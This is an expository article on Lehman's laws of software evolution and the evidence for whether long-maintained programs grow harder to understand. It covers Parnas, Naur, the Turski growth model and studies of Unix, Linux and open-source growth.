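# Laws of software evolution and the growth of complexity in long-maintained programs

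## The laws of software evolution and the terms they use

The laws of software evolution are eight statements about how programs change over years of use. Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at IBM and later at Imperial College London, formulated them between 1974 and 1996, at first with his IBM colleague Laszlo Belady. The best known is the law of increasing complexity, under which a program that keeps changing becomes more complex and harder to change unless someone works to prevent it. The laws bear on whether people necessarily understand a program that people wrote.

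One person who writes a short program can usually understand all of it, at least for a while. Belady and Lehman, in *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, thought that no one person could understand all of a large program, which is close to true by their definition of "large". They called a program large if it reflects a variety of human interests and activities, whatever its number of lines, and they held that such a program lies "beyond the intellectual grasp of a single individual". A group has to write it, and each member knows a part. Belady and Lehman explained that partial knowledge is a problem because whoever changes the program works on its smallest details, yet has to know what the change will do everywhere else.

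### How the laws arose

Godfrey and German recount in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws* that IBM hired Lehman in 1964 to help build computers, then asked him in 1968 to study its programming practices instead. IBM seems to have been motivated by rivalry with Bell Labs. According to Salon's *A unified theory of software evolution* (2002), Bell Labs managers had been boasting about how much code their developers produced, and IBM's managers wanted proof that their own developers kept up.

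Lehman studied OS/360, the operating system of IBM's mainframe computers. Its programmers were writing code at a steady rate but debugging each module (a piece of the program handled as a unit) less and less. Lehman did not believe they had stopped making mistakes, and he predicted serious trouble for the system. According to Godfrey and German, he also noticed that programmers judged themselves by lines written and tests passed while losing sight of the product as a whole.

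His 1969 report was confidential. It had no effect on how IBM developed software, as Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013) write in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, a survey of four decades of research on the laws. By 1971, Salon reports, IBM's developers had run into complexity problems while adding virtual memory to OS/360, and the company eventually split the system in two.

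The data behind the first laws appear in Belady and Lehman (1976), *A model of large program development*. For each release of OS/360, they recorded the date, the size, the number of modules added, deleted or changed, and figures for labour, machine time and cost. Individual releases varied, but the averages were surprisingly smooth. The system grew by roughly 200 modules per release, and programmers handled about eleven modules a day throughout, despite changes in tools, methods and staffing.

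Belady and Lehman had no direct measure of complexity, so they used the share of all modules that programmers had to handle in preparing a release. Leaving aside cyclical and random variation, the curve they fitted was

C = 0.14 + 0.0012 R²

where C is that share and R is the release's place in the sequence. On this curve programmers handled about one module in seven for the first release in the series and about 62 in every hundred for the twentieth. The reasoning is that in a well-structured program a change stays in one place, whereas in a tangled one it spreads.

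This is thin evidence for a law, as Belady and Lehman acknowledged. They had 21 observations of one system, and an exponential curve also fitted the data. The share of modules handled will rise if a release contains more ambitious changes, whatever state the code is in. They called their definition "clearly inadequate" and kept it because they had real data for it.

### The wording of the laws

Lehman stated three laws in his 1974 inaugural lecture at Imperial College, which was reprinted in 1978 as *Programs, Cities, Students*. He added two more in 1978 and suggested a sixth in a 1991 footnote. In 1996, *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* restated the older laws and added the last two, bringing the total to eight.

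| Law | 1974 version | 1996 version |
|---|---|---|
| I. Continuing change | A system in use keeps changing until replacing it is cheaper | A program in use must keep adapting, or it becomes less and less satisfactory |
| II. Increasing complexity (in 1974, "increasing entropy") | Entropy rises with time unless someone works to hold or reduce it | Complexity rises as the program evolves unless someone works to hold or reduce it |
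| III. Self-regulation (in 1974, "statistically smooth growth") | Growth looks random close up but follows smooth long-run trends | The process regulates itself, and its measures are close to normally distributed |
| IV. Conservation of organisational stability | (added 1978) | The average rate of work stays constant over the program's life |
| V. Conservation of familiarity | (added 1978) | Successive releases have about the same amount of content |
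| VI. Continuing growth | (idea raised 1991) | Functions must keep increasing to keep users satisfied |
| VII. Declining quality | (added 1996) | Users see quality fall unless maintainers keep adapting the program to its surroundings |
| VIII. Feedback system | (added 1996) | Development is a system of many feedback loops, and anyone who wants to improve it must treat it as one |

The wording of the fifth law has changed over time. In 1978 it described a safe limit on growth per release, and in 1996 it described constant content. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, described it as a tendency for growth per release to decline. A claim that a study confirmed the fifth law is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the version.

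The changes to the second law matter more here. The 1974 wording referred to entropy, a physics term for disorder, which Belady and Lehman described in 1976 as the "unstructuredness" of the system. By 1978 Lehman had replaced "entropy" with "complexity", a change Herraiz and colleagues attribute to the research vocabulary of the time. The 1978 version still tied complexity to "deteriorating structure", but the 1996 version dropped that phrase and left complexity undefined. Lehman continued to use entropy in his explanations and suggested that the law might be an analogue, or even an instance, of the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists can calculate entropy, but Lehman gave no formula or unit for the entropy of a program. Later researchers have had to choose their own measure, and their findings depend partly on that choice.

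Under the law, complexity grows unless maintainers work to hold it down. Lehman called this work "antiregressive". A plainer name is clean-up work, meaning effort that goes into structure and documentation rather than new features. A program whose complexity falls therefore does not refute the law if its maintainers did enough clean-up work. This condition also makes the law hard to test, because a test requires knowing how much clean-up work they did, and release records seldom separate it from other work.

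Critics objected to the word "law" from the start. They argued that managers and programmers decide what happens to a program, so education or a change of policy could alter the pattern. Lehman replied that the pattern comes from the joint behaviour of many people and organisations, which software engineering does not control and must accept as given. Lehman and Ramil compared this to how people in an economy face supply and demand. Lehman also conceded that "strong intuition" had played a part in his choice of word, and that he had never derived the laws from statistical models of the five or so systems he had studied. It seems fairest to read them as generalisations like those social scientists make, which can be expected to have exceptions, though how many is disputed.

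### S-type, P-type and E-type programs

In the 1970s Lehman applied his laws to "large" programs, by which he came to mean programs that at least two groups had worked on within one management structure. Size was a poor criterion, because programs of similar size could behave quite differently. In 1980 he dropped it and classified programs by their relation to the world.

An S-type program has a complete formal specification, and the only test is whether the program meets it. Lehman and Ramil give compilers as an example. A compiler translates code in a programming language into machine instructions, and the language's definition determines which translations are correct. If the language changes, someone writes a new specification, and in Lehman's scheme a compiler that meets it is a new program.

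A P-type program addresses a problem that people can state exactly but cannot solve exactly in practice. Chess is the example in Lehman and Ramil's *Evolution in Software and Related Areas*. The rules are short and fixed, but no computer can search every possible game, so programmers must use approximations. The program may improve as they learn more about the problem, even though the game stays the same.

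An E-type program serves or models some human activity. Godfrey and German mention the point-of-sale system in a shop, which has to calculate tax. When the tax law changes, the system starts calculating the wrong tax although nobody has touched the code. Using the program also changes the activity around it. Lehman said, "The moment you install that program, the environment changes." Staff find new ways of working and ask for features they had not thought of before.

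This is why the laws cover only E-type programs. The laws describe what happens over a long series of releases under outside pressure, which a correct S-type program does not face. P-type programs were a borderline case. In 1980 Lehman expected them to change endlessly too, according to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a summary of his paper of the same name. He and Ramil later stopped treating them separately because, they argued, a P-type program in real use comes to need change just as an E-type program does.

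A program of one class can also contain modules of another. Lehman held that programmers can always keep dividing an E-type program until they can write every module as an S-type program. Each module then has an exact specification and can be proved correct, but the program as a whole has no complete specification.

### What "complexity" means

Herraiz and colleagues summarise three senses of complexity that Lehman distinguished. Internal complexity concerns the structure of the code. Intrinsic complexity concerns the dependencies between parts of the program, which come from how its task divides into subtasks. External complexity concerns how easily someone with the documentation can understand the code.

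In a payroll program, a tangled loop adds to internal complexity. A tax calculation that depends on results from the sick-leave calculation adds to intrinsic complexity. External complexity is high if a new maintainer cannot work out from the manual why one employee's pay was wrong.

External complexity matters most for whether people understand what people wrote, but it is also the hardest kind to measure. It depends on the documents and the reader as well as on the code, so it can rise while the code stays the same, for instance when the manual falls out of date. No tool can measure it from the source text, so someone has to give people a task and see how they do.

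Researchers who compare hundreds of versions of a program cannot do that, so they count something in the code. A common choice is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, and for simple code it equals the number of decisions plus one. Here is a function that sets a delivery fee:

```python
def delivery_fee(weight, member):
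    fee = 5
    if weight > 20: fee = 12
    if member: fee = 0
    return fee
```

The function has two decisions, so its cyclomatic complexity is 3. The formal definition gives the same answer. It represents the function as a graph, with a node for each condition, each assignment and the final return, and an arrow for each step the computer can take from one node to another. For a single function, the complexity is E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N the number of nodes. This graph has seven arrows and six nodes, and 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. A parcel can take four routes through the function, since it may be light or heavy and the customer may or may not be a member, but only three routes are independent because the fourth recombines steps from the others.

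The measure captures little more than part of internal complexity. Swapping the two "if" lines leaves it at 3, but a member with a heavy parcel now pays 12 instead of getting free delivery. Renaming "member" to "x7" also leaves it at 3, though the code becomes harder to read. It also matters whether a study reports a total or an average. If a program consists of this one function and someone adds two functions with no decisions in them, each scoring 1, the total rises from 3 to 5 while the average falls from 3 to about 1.7.

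### Rule bases and two kinds of understanding

A rule base is a program written as separate if-then rules, with a general engine that decides which rule applies. The delivery function could become a rule base with two rules: if the parcel weighs more than 20, the fee is 12; if the customer is a member, the fee is 0. Both rules have local readability, which means that a reader can tell what a single function or rule does on its own.

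When a member has a heavy parcel, both rules match. Neither rule alone determines the result, because it depends on how the engine chooses between them. Getting it right requires some whole-system understanding, which is the ability to predict what the whole program will do and what a change to it will affect. This is easy with two rules. In their chapter on large systems, Belady and Lehman argued more generally that dividing a program into parts helps people understand it to the extent that they can deduce the system's behaviour from the behaviour of its parts.

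The answer to the opening question may well be yes for each rule but no for the program. It also depends on which people are meant, since a thirty-year-old program may no longer be maintained by anyone who wrote it.

No single kind of evidence settles the matter. Release histories cover real programs over many years and can show whether a measure such as cyclomatic complexity rises, but not whether anyone understood the code. Experiments in which AI coding agents repeatedly extend the same program let researchers rerun its history under different conditions, which would be very expensive with human programmers. However, they don't show whether humans would have produced the same code. Research on program comprehension, or how people come to understand a program, tests understanding directly, but mostly on code far smaller than OS/360. Field studies cover legacy systems, which are old programs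 still in use that their owners find hard to change or replace. These studies rely heavily on reports from the people responsible for the systems, and systems that cause no trouble are less likely to be studied. Reports from individual rule bases give the closest view of how readable rules accumulate over the years. They can establish that a difficulty occurs, but not how common it is.

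## Theories of why maintained programs become harder to understand

According to some theories, maintained programs become harder to understand because each change damages their structure a little, and the damage adds up. According to others, understanding exists mainly in the heads of the people who work on a program, and is lost when they leave, even if the code is in good order. These explanations overlap, because people who don't understand a program are likely to damage it when they change it. But they imply different remedies. A company should pay for clean-up work if the problem is structure, and try to keep its programmers if the problem is lost knowledge.

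### Lehman's feedback argument

Lehman's argument starts from the premise that using a program creates demand for changes to it. He adds that some of this demand exists from the first release, because designers never have the time or money to automate everything. Users do the missing steps by hand, which becomes the slow, irritating part of the job, so they ask for those steps to be automated. Designers also rely on assumptions about the business and its surroundings, and more of these become false over time.

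Programmers meet the demand by making one change on top of another. Many of these changes serve needs that the designers did not plan for, so they connect parts that the original design kept separate. Suppose a shop's system keeps all its prices in one currency, and the shop starts selling abroad. The quickest solution is to convert the currency in the module that prints invoices. Refunds and sales reports now depend on that module in a way the design did not provide for, and anyone who works on refunds has to know about it. Lehman claims that such connections multiply without any plan.

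Later changes then take more work, because programmers have more connections to trace and more chances to miss one. In *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman, Ramil and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop. The program grows to meet users' requests. Growth makes it harder to understand and raises the error rate, so the team spends more time on repairs and clean-up, and growth slows until the code is in better shape. They thought this might explain why large and small additions alternated in the history of OS/360. They also suspected that the system became unstable after its twentieth release because market demand had made that release too big.

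The weakest step in the argument is the claim that change leads to disorder, since a programmer could in principle fit every change neatly into the existing structure. Lehman's comparison with the second law of thermodynamics doesn't help much here. A gas spreads out because its molecules move at random and there are far more ways to be spread out than bunched up, but programmers do not make changes at random. The argument is incomplete without a reason why so many of their changes harm the structure.

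### Parnas on software ageing

David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his work on program design, offers one theory in *Software Aging* (1994). He begins with the objection that a program is a mathematical object and so does not decay. He accepts this but thinks it irrelevant, because owners still find their old programs increasingly burdensome, which he attributes to two causes.

Programs can age through what Parnas calls "lack of movement", where the owners fail to update a program while users come to expect more. This kind of aging does not make a program harder to understand. Parnas said that his first software product, written in 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would want to use it.

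Maintained programs become harder to understand because of "ignorant surgery", meaning changes made by people who don't know the program's design concept. The designer usually had a simple concept in mind, and someone who knows it can find the parts that a change should affect. People who don't know it make changes that break its rules, so later readers have to know both the rules and the exceptions. After many such changes, the original designers no longer understand the program, and the people who changed it never did. Maintainers in a hurry also leave the documentation as it was, and it becomes steadily less accurate. The program also grows, because adding new code is easier than modifying old code that nobody understands well. A change that once affected one or two places may then affect many.

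Parnas's main remedy was to design for change. Designers estimate which kinds of change are likely and confine the code for each kind to a small part of the program. In the shop's system, they might have put everything to do with currency in one module. He thought few programmers worked this way, partly because they naturally divide a program into processing steps and partly because managers worry about the next deadline. Even careful designers can only guess at the future, so he considered ageing inevitable, though owners could slow it.

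His evidence is professional experience. He mentions old products with more than 2,000 known but unrepaired bugs, and early cases in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. He does not say how common such cases are. Still, his account fills the gap in Lehman's argument by proposing that structure decays because the people changing the program don't know what the structure was for.

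### The balance between new features and clean-up work

Murray Woodside's 1980 model, which Herraiz and colleagues call the first mathematical model of software evolution, treats the life of a program as a balance between new features and clean-up work. In *An Approach to System Dynamics Modelling*, Kahen, Lehman and colleagues later used an idea from this model and two models from the 1970s, that productivity falls when total feature work gets too far ahead of total clean-up work. One advantage of this approach is that it needs no measure of complexity, since complexity enters only through its effect on productivity.

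In a simplified example with invented numbers, a team has 100 days for each release and needs 30 of them to keep the code in order. Each release without this clean-up adds a tenth of the original time to every later feature. Output is measured in features that would have taken one day each at the start.

| Release | Output with clean-up | Output without clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 91 |
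| 5 | 70 | 71 |
| 6 | 70 | 67 |
| 11 | 70 | 50 |

The team that skips clean-up delivers more in each of the first five releases, and its total output stays ahead until the eleventh. A manager who expects to move on within a few releases therefore has a good reason to skip clean-up, which fits Parnas's complaint about deadlines.

The example also shows that Lehman's argument assumes clean-up takes a larger share of a team's time as a program gets bigger. He held that growth slows as a program ages whether or not the team does clean-up work, because time spent on clean-up is not available for features. But in the example, the program whose team does its clean-up grows at a steady 70. The assumption may well be true of many programs, but it doesn't follow from limited resources alone.

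Kahen and colleagues built a fuller simulation, in which the team starts clean-up once productivity drops below a threshold. When they set the share of effort spent on clean-up to zero, the simulated growth closely matched 15 years of real growth in a large operational support system. They then simulated another seven and a half years and found that putting 30% of effort into clean-up would considerably extend the system's useful life. They also warned that, beyond some point, extra clean-up is worth less than the features it displaces.

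Kahen and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the growth curve and had no data from the real project to check those values against. They counted the match as support for the law of increasing complexity. This seems too generous, because they had written the effect of increasing complexity into the equations. The simulation shows that the law is compatible with one real growth curve.

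### Turski's growth model

Władysław Turski, a Warsaw computer scientist who worked with Lehman, proposed a much simpler model in 1996. If S is the current size in modules and E is a constant amount of effort per release, then

next size = S + E / S²

The same effort adds fewer modules as the program grows. If the program's size S is 1,000 modules and the effort E is 100 million, the first increment is E/S², or 100 modules.

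| Release | Size before | Modules added | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 83 | 1,183 |
| 3 | 1,183 | 71 | 1,254 |
| 4 | 1,254 | 64 | 1,318 |

To find the long-run pattern, it helps to treat growth as continuous, as Turski (2002), in *The reference model for smooth growth of software systems revisited*, later did. If t is the number of releases so far, then

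dS/dt = E / S²

Multiplying both sides by S² gives S² dS/dt = E. The left side is the rate at which S³/3 changes, so S³/3 increases by E with every release. Starting from size S₀,

S³ = S₀³ + 3Et

Once 3Et is much larger than S₀³, the starting size hardly matters, and S is roughly the cube root of 3Et. Size therefore grows as the cube root of time, measured in releases. For the program in the table, the full formula, including S₀³, gives 1,301 modules after four releases, slightly below the 1,318 from the step-by-step calculation. By the same formula, the program takes about 23 releases to double to 2,000 modules and another 187 to double again.

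The predicted cube-root growth depends on the assumption that the effort needed to add one module rises with the square of the program's size. If that effort did not depend on size, the program would grow linearly. If it rose in proportion to size, the program would grow as the square root of time. The cube-root curve follows mathematically from the inverse-square assumption, so deriving it adds no evidence that programs behave this way. The curve also depends on the effort spent, E, staying constant. If the company hired enough programmers for E to rise with the square of the program's size, growth would be linear again.

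The number of pairs of modules that could affect each other grows roughly with the square of the number of modules, from about half a million pairs in a program of 1,000 modules to about two million in a program of 2,000. This might justify the square if most pairs interacted, but a main purpose of good design is to prevent that. Godfrey and German give the example of device drivers, the parts of an operating system that control particular pieces of hardware. Drivers make up more than 60% of Linux's source code, yet they are mostly independent of one another and communicate with the rest of the system through a fairly narrow interface. Adding another thousand drivers would greatly increase S without making the rest of Linux much harder to understand.

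Lehman and colleagues preferred Turski's model to a straight line, although the two fitted their data about equally well. One of their reasons was that no system can grow forever, but his cube-root curve has no upper limit either. They acknowledged that they did not know whether E measured the effort going into a release or the work coming out of it, or what its units were.

### Whether slower growth implies greater complexity

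Lehman and colleagues nevertheless took the model's fit to a banking system from the company Logica as support for the law of increasing complexity. This inference is weak because the model contains only a count of modules and a constant, and several things other than increasing complexity would also slow a program's growth.

Demand might fall, since a banking system may eventually do most of what banks want from it. Under Lehman's sixth law, users' demands continue, but that law is another part of the theory being tested, so it can't rule this out. The company might also move programmers to a newer product. Or it might issue releases more often, in which case each one would add less even if the program grew just as fast over a year. This last possibility is a concern with the Logica data, in which one release added four modules and another added 381.

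Other records could separate these explanations. If complexity is slowing development, unmet requests should pile up and similar changes should take longer than they used to. If demand has fallen, the backlog should shrink while a typical change takes about as long as before. If clean-up work has displaced features, timesheets might show it. Size alone can't distinguish between these cases. Lehman's own research project seems to have reached a similar view. Herraiz and colleagues report that by 1999 it regarded seven of the eight laws as confirmed and the law of increasing complexity as unconfirmed, for lack of data.

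### Naur on theory building

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main result of programming is the understanding that the programmers build up, and that code and documents are by-products. The structural accounts instead treat understanding as something a reader gets from the code and its documents. Naur called the programmers' understanding a "theory", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

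According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can do three things that documents cannot fully convey. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and why the program leaves other things out. They can say why each part is the way it is. When someone asks for a change, they can see which existing facility it resembles, and therefore where it belongs.

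He considered this last ability impossible to write down, because nobody can reduce the recognition of similarity to rules. People recognise faces and tunes without being able to state their criteria. Similarly, a student who can recite Newton's laws doesn't have Newton's theory until they can see that the laws apply to both pendulums and planets.

His main example is a good compiler that group A had written for a programming language. Group B wanted to build a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, starting from group A's work. It received the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, when group B proposed ways to add the extensions, it ignored facilities that were discussed at length in the documentation and instead suggested patches that would have ruined the compiler's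 simple structure. Members of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design.

With this help, group B produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in its organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

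Naur also described a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The manufacturer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could think of no further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the manufacturer, yet they regularly ran into problems that the fault-finders could easily resolve.

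Naur concluded from such cases that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To keep a program alive, new programmers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under a teacher's guidance.

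Naur's account also explains structural decay. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all do what the users asked. Some extend the design naturally while others are patches, and in Naur's view only someone who has the theory can tell the difference. If he was right, a count such as cyclomatic complexity will miss much of the damage from patches.

The compiler does not fit Lehman's scheme well. Under that scheme, compilers are S-type programs, so a change in the language should lead to a new program. Group B and its successors instead kept editing the old text, and its structure decayed much as Lehman would have expected of an E-type program. Loss of knowledge can apparently ruin a program even when its specification is exact.

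Naur's evidence is slight. His cases came from his own experience or from people with first-hand knowledge, and he had no comparison group. In the compiler case, good documents did not lead a motivated team, Group B, to the right design in the time it had, but the team might have done better with another six months of study or more experienced members. Deadlines could also have caused the decay over the following ten years, since programmers who understand a design well sometimes patch it anyway.

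### Whether text alone can restore understanding

Naur wrote that rebuilding a program's theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". In the same passage he called such a revival "at best costly" and said it may produce a theory that differs from the original and does not quite match the code. These statements are compatible if "impossible" refers to recovering the original team's theory and "costly" to building some theory that works. He added that new programmers would seldom have only documents to work from, because someone would usually know a little of what the first team knew.

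The weaker claim is the one that matters to the owner of an old program. A maintainer needs to predict what the program will do and change it without breaking it, but doesn't need to think exactly as the original programmers did. Experiments could test whether people can learn to do this from the text, and how long it takes them. Group A's reviews of group B's proposals suggest one design. Researchers could give newcomers only the code and documents, then ask the original programmers to judge the changes they propose. If newcomers regularly proposed changes that the original programmers would have made, the stronger claim would look mistaken.

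*Holding A Theory*, by the blogger codepoetics, argues that a program's text transmits part of its theory as traces that a reader can follow. Codepoetics thinks that language models are extremely good at following these traces but lack the theory, and so tend to extend programs in odd ways. This is one programmer's impression, but it shows how a reader might continue the patterns in a program without knowing what they are for.

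Naur advised throwing the old program text away and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. He thought this would cost no more, and possibly less, but gave no figures. His advice assumes that the new team can find out what the program has to do, but in a program that has run for decades, some of the requirements may be recorded only in the code.

### Whether the law of increasing complexity can be tested

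A different problem with Lehman's law is that its "unless" clause lets a defender attribute any fall in complexity to clean-up work, so critics can fairly ask what result would count against the law.

Lehman's law says that a program grows more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. The law can be tested despite that condition. A program that people changed heavily for years with little clean-up, and that became no more complex, would count against it. To recognise such a program, researchers would need to choose a measure of complexity in advance and have a record of clean-up work that did not depend on whether complexity fell.

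Herraiz and colleagues found that none of the publications on Lehman's theory of software evolution specify metrics or procedures for verifying its laws. If a theory does not specify its measures, its defenders can reject one after seeing the result. This problem arose after a study in 2000 found that Linux was growing at an accelerating rate. Lehman and his collaborators called the case an anomaly and objected that the study had counted lines of code, while they counted modules. Herraiz and colleagues answer that several comparisons, some covering thousands of programs, have found the two kinds of size measure comparable.

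It is also unclear what counts as work. A programmer may spend an extra hour fitting a new feature into the existing structure, and the project's records will list that hour as feature work. Parnas's careful designer does much of the work before the first release. If all such care counts, the law amounts to little more than the claim that careless changes make programs more complex, which hardly anyone would deny. The law is much stronger if only separate clean-up work counts, and a well-run project might then refute it.

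Lehman answered critics by describing the laws as an emerging theory that would gain or lose support as evidence accumulated, and he conceded in 1996 that they did not yet have statistically significant support. Juan Fernández-Ramil, his long-time collaborator, and others argued that the laws depend on one another, so a study of real programs cannot isolate one of them, and that researchers should also use simulation. Simulation can help work out what the laws imply together, but it cannot establish that they are true. Godfrey and German suggest that the laws can also serve as advice to expect pressure for change and to set aside effort for controlling complexity. That is probably good advice, but its usefulness is not evidence that complexity rises in most programs.

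Lehman's claim that growth slows with or without clean-up work is easier to test, because the "unless" clause cannot be used to explain away counterexamples. The claim applies where resources are limited, so a test needs data on effort as well as size. A program that grew at a constant rate for many years with a team of constant size would contradict the claim, however much clean-up the team had done.

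## What the release histories of real systems show

Researchers who have examined release histories agree that programs in use keep changing and growing. They disagree about whether the programs also become more complex, and many studies of open-source software contradict the law of increasing complexity, at least by the measures they used. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

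### Commercial systems

Belady and Lehman found that OS/360 programmers had to handle a growing share of the modules in each release. In 1982 Lawrence applied the same measure, along with programmer productivity, to several operating systems and batch-processing systems with histories of three to nine years. Later accounts of the results conflict. Herraiz and colleagues report that Lawrence confirmed the laws of continuing change and increasing complexity. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, report that Lawrence found little support for any law except continuing change. Lawrence had complained that the laws lacked precise definitions of "complexity" and "changes", which may allow both readings.

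Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis compared three lines of the Unix operating system: the research versions from Bell Labs (1971 to 1987), the academic versions from the University of California at Berkeley, and the commercial versions from a Bell support group (1983 to 1986). All three lines kept changing, but growth slowed only in the commercial line. The research versions grew quickly, and the Berkeley versions grew at an increasing rate. Pirzada concluded that commercial pressure limits growth and makes structure deteriorate, which would fit Parnas's complaint about deadlines. But as Herraiz and colleagues describe the thesis, the main sign of deterioration was the slower growth itself. Growth may have slowed instead because paying customers wanted fewer new features, and the three years of commercial releases are a short period for judging an operating system's growth.

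Spinellis and Avgeriou later studied almost five decades of Unix releases, following the line that led to FreeBSD, a descendant of the Berkeley versions. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Two Studies of Software Evolution* (2021), a blog post about recent research, they found that Unix grew at a mostly uniform rate and that its developers controlled its cyclomatic complexity very closely. The law of increasing complexity allows for such work. Unless the number of developers rose a great deal, however, uniform growth over such a long period is hard to reconcile with Lehman's further claim that growth slows even when developers do clean-up work.

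In the 1990s, Lehman's FEAST project (Feedback, Evolution and Software Technology) studied industrial systems. Turski's model fitted their growth well. In 1997 the researchers said their findings supported the law of increasing complexity, but by 1999 they regarded it as unconfirmed.

Two other studies of industrial code support the law more directly. Mens (2016), in *Research trends in structural software complexity*, reports that Manduchi and Taliercio followed a proprietary Java application and found that its complexity rose while nobody restructured it. This fits the law, though the study covers only one program. Eick and colleagues, in *Does Code Decay?* (2001), used the change records of a telephone switching system and concluded that its code had decayed, meaning that it was harder to change than it should have been. They looked for signs of decay in the cost of changes, the time they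 took and the quality of the changed software.

Eick and colleagues examined the difficulty of changes directly instead of inferring it from the structure of the code. This is a clear advantage, but it requires detailed records from inside a company. Israeli and Feitelson note in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that researchers have struggled to obtain good data on large commercial systems. Most have turned to open-source programs, where anyone can download every release but nobody has recorded how long the changes took.

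### Growth in open-source programs

Linux is the best-known apparent counterexample to the laws. Godfrey and Tu measured 96 releases from 1994 to 2000, during which the source code grew from about 200,000 lines to more than two million. Its size rose roughly with the square of time, so growth sped up, whereas Turski's model predicts that growth slows down.

Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied Linux, several other operating systems and a range of applications. They found that accelerating growth like that of Linux was exceptional and that many of the programs grew in a straight line. Herraiz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2005 paper, later described it as confirming the Linux result across 19 projects, which seems to overstate its findings. Straight-line growth is still faster than Turski's model allows.

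The largest sample is Koch's, with 8,621 projects from SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source software. Koch fitted a growth curve to each project's lines of code. Most projects grew steadily or at a declining rate, but about 40% accelerated, and these were usually large projects with many participants. Herraiz and colleagues discount many of the projects that seemed to obey the laws, because more than two thirds of the sample had only one developer and an abandoned project has a flat curve that looks like slowing growth. They conclude that most projects still being developed grew without constraint. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the figures they cite, which do not include the share of large, active projects that accelerated.

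In a 2013 survey, Herraiz and colleagues compiled nine studies of open-source programs. All nine support the laws of continuing change and continuing growth, but eight count at least partly against the law of increasing complexity. In the ninth, Bauer and Pizka reviewed eight projects qualitatively, without taking measurements, and found that the laws held. Herraiz and colleagues concluded that the laws of continuing change and continuing growth seem valid, that many studies had contradicted the law of increasing complexity, and that the evidence on the other laws was inconsistent. They added that, judging by the data, later changes do not seem harder to make than earlier ones.

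Eight of the nine studies reported evidence against the law, which is a serious problem for it and does not depend on one unusual program. But five of the eight measured only size. Their argument is that increasing complexity should slow growth, and growth did not slow, so complexity did not increase. Lehman's side can hardly object, because FEAST used the same inference in the other direction when it took slowing growth as support for the law.

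The inference is as weak here as it was for slowing growth. An open-source project might add more code each year because volunteers keep joining, even if each change gets harder. If a team doubles in size while the average change takes 50% longer, its output still rises by a third. Neamtiu and colleagues note that open-source teams tend to grow.

In a study published in 2009, Fernández-Ramil and others measured both code size and effort in 11 large open-source programs, including the compiler GCC and the image editor GIMP. They estimated effort by counting the months in which each contributor was active, and concluded that complexity was not slowing the programs' growth. This is better evidence against Lehman's theory than a growth curve alone, and Fernández-Ramil had spent years working on that theory. The evidence is still rough, because an active month could represent one hour's work or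 two hundred.

### Lines, modules and dates

In 1998, before the dispute over Linux, Lehman's group objected to counting lines of code. They argued that a line of code has no fixed meaning in terms of what the program does, and that the number of lines needed for a given function depends largely on the programmer's taste and habits. They thought a module corresponds better to a piece of functionality.

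Lehman and Belady also had a practical reason for counting modules. They did not have the source code of the systems they studied, just a few figures that companies gave them for each release, including the number of modules. Because they had only one set of figures per release, they used the release number as a substitute for time.

Neamtiu and colleagues, who had access to source code, counted lines rather than modules because modules vary greatly in size and a module count misses any growth inside them. At the end of their study, the database program SQLite had about 1,100 lines per module and the file-transfer server Vsftpd had about 410. The choice of measure may matter little in practice if Herraiz and colleagues are right that the two are comparable.

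The choice between dates and release numbers could matter more. Open-source developers sometimes publish two releases within days and then wait months for the next, so a curve plotted by release number can bend for reasons unrelated to the code. Israeli and Feitelson therefore plotted Linux by date, using 810 versions from March 1994 to August 2008. They found that growth accelerated at first but had been linear since the 2.5 series. They also found that the accelerating curve was made up of straight segments, and that the growth of individual parts of the system had not been accelerating. Godfrey and Tu's result was correct for the years they studied, but the pattern was not permanent.

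Whichever unit researchers choose, it measures size. To find out whether complexity has increased, they need a separate measure, which raises its own problem.

### Averages and totals

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions with an average cyclomatic complexity of 8, meaning an average of eight independent paths through each function, for a total complexity of 8,000. Over the years, its developers add another 1,000 functions with an average complexity of 4.

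| | Functions | Average paths per function | Total paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Added code | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Whole program | 2,000 | 6 | 12,000 |

The average complexity per function has fallen from 8 to 6, even though the original functions are unchanged, while the total has risen from 8,000 to 12,000. Researchers will therefore say that the program contradicts the law of increasing complexity if they report the average, but that it obeys the law if they report the total.

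Neither figure is a good test on its own. Every function has at least one path, so the total rises whenever a program gains functions, unless developers remove paths elsewhere. If the total were the test, the law of increasing complexity would add little to the law of continuing growth. The average can fall, so it can contradict the law, but it can also fall just because developers add simple functions. Which figure matters depends on the task. The lower average helps a programmer who has to read one function picked at random, but a programmer who needs to understand the whole system has 12,000 paths to deal with instead of 8,000, plus any connections between the old and new functions.

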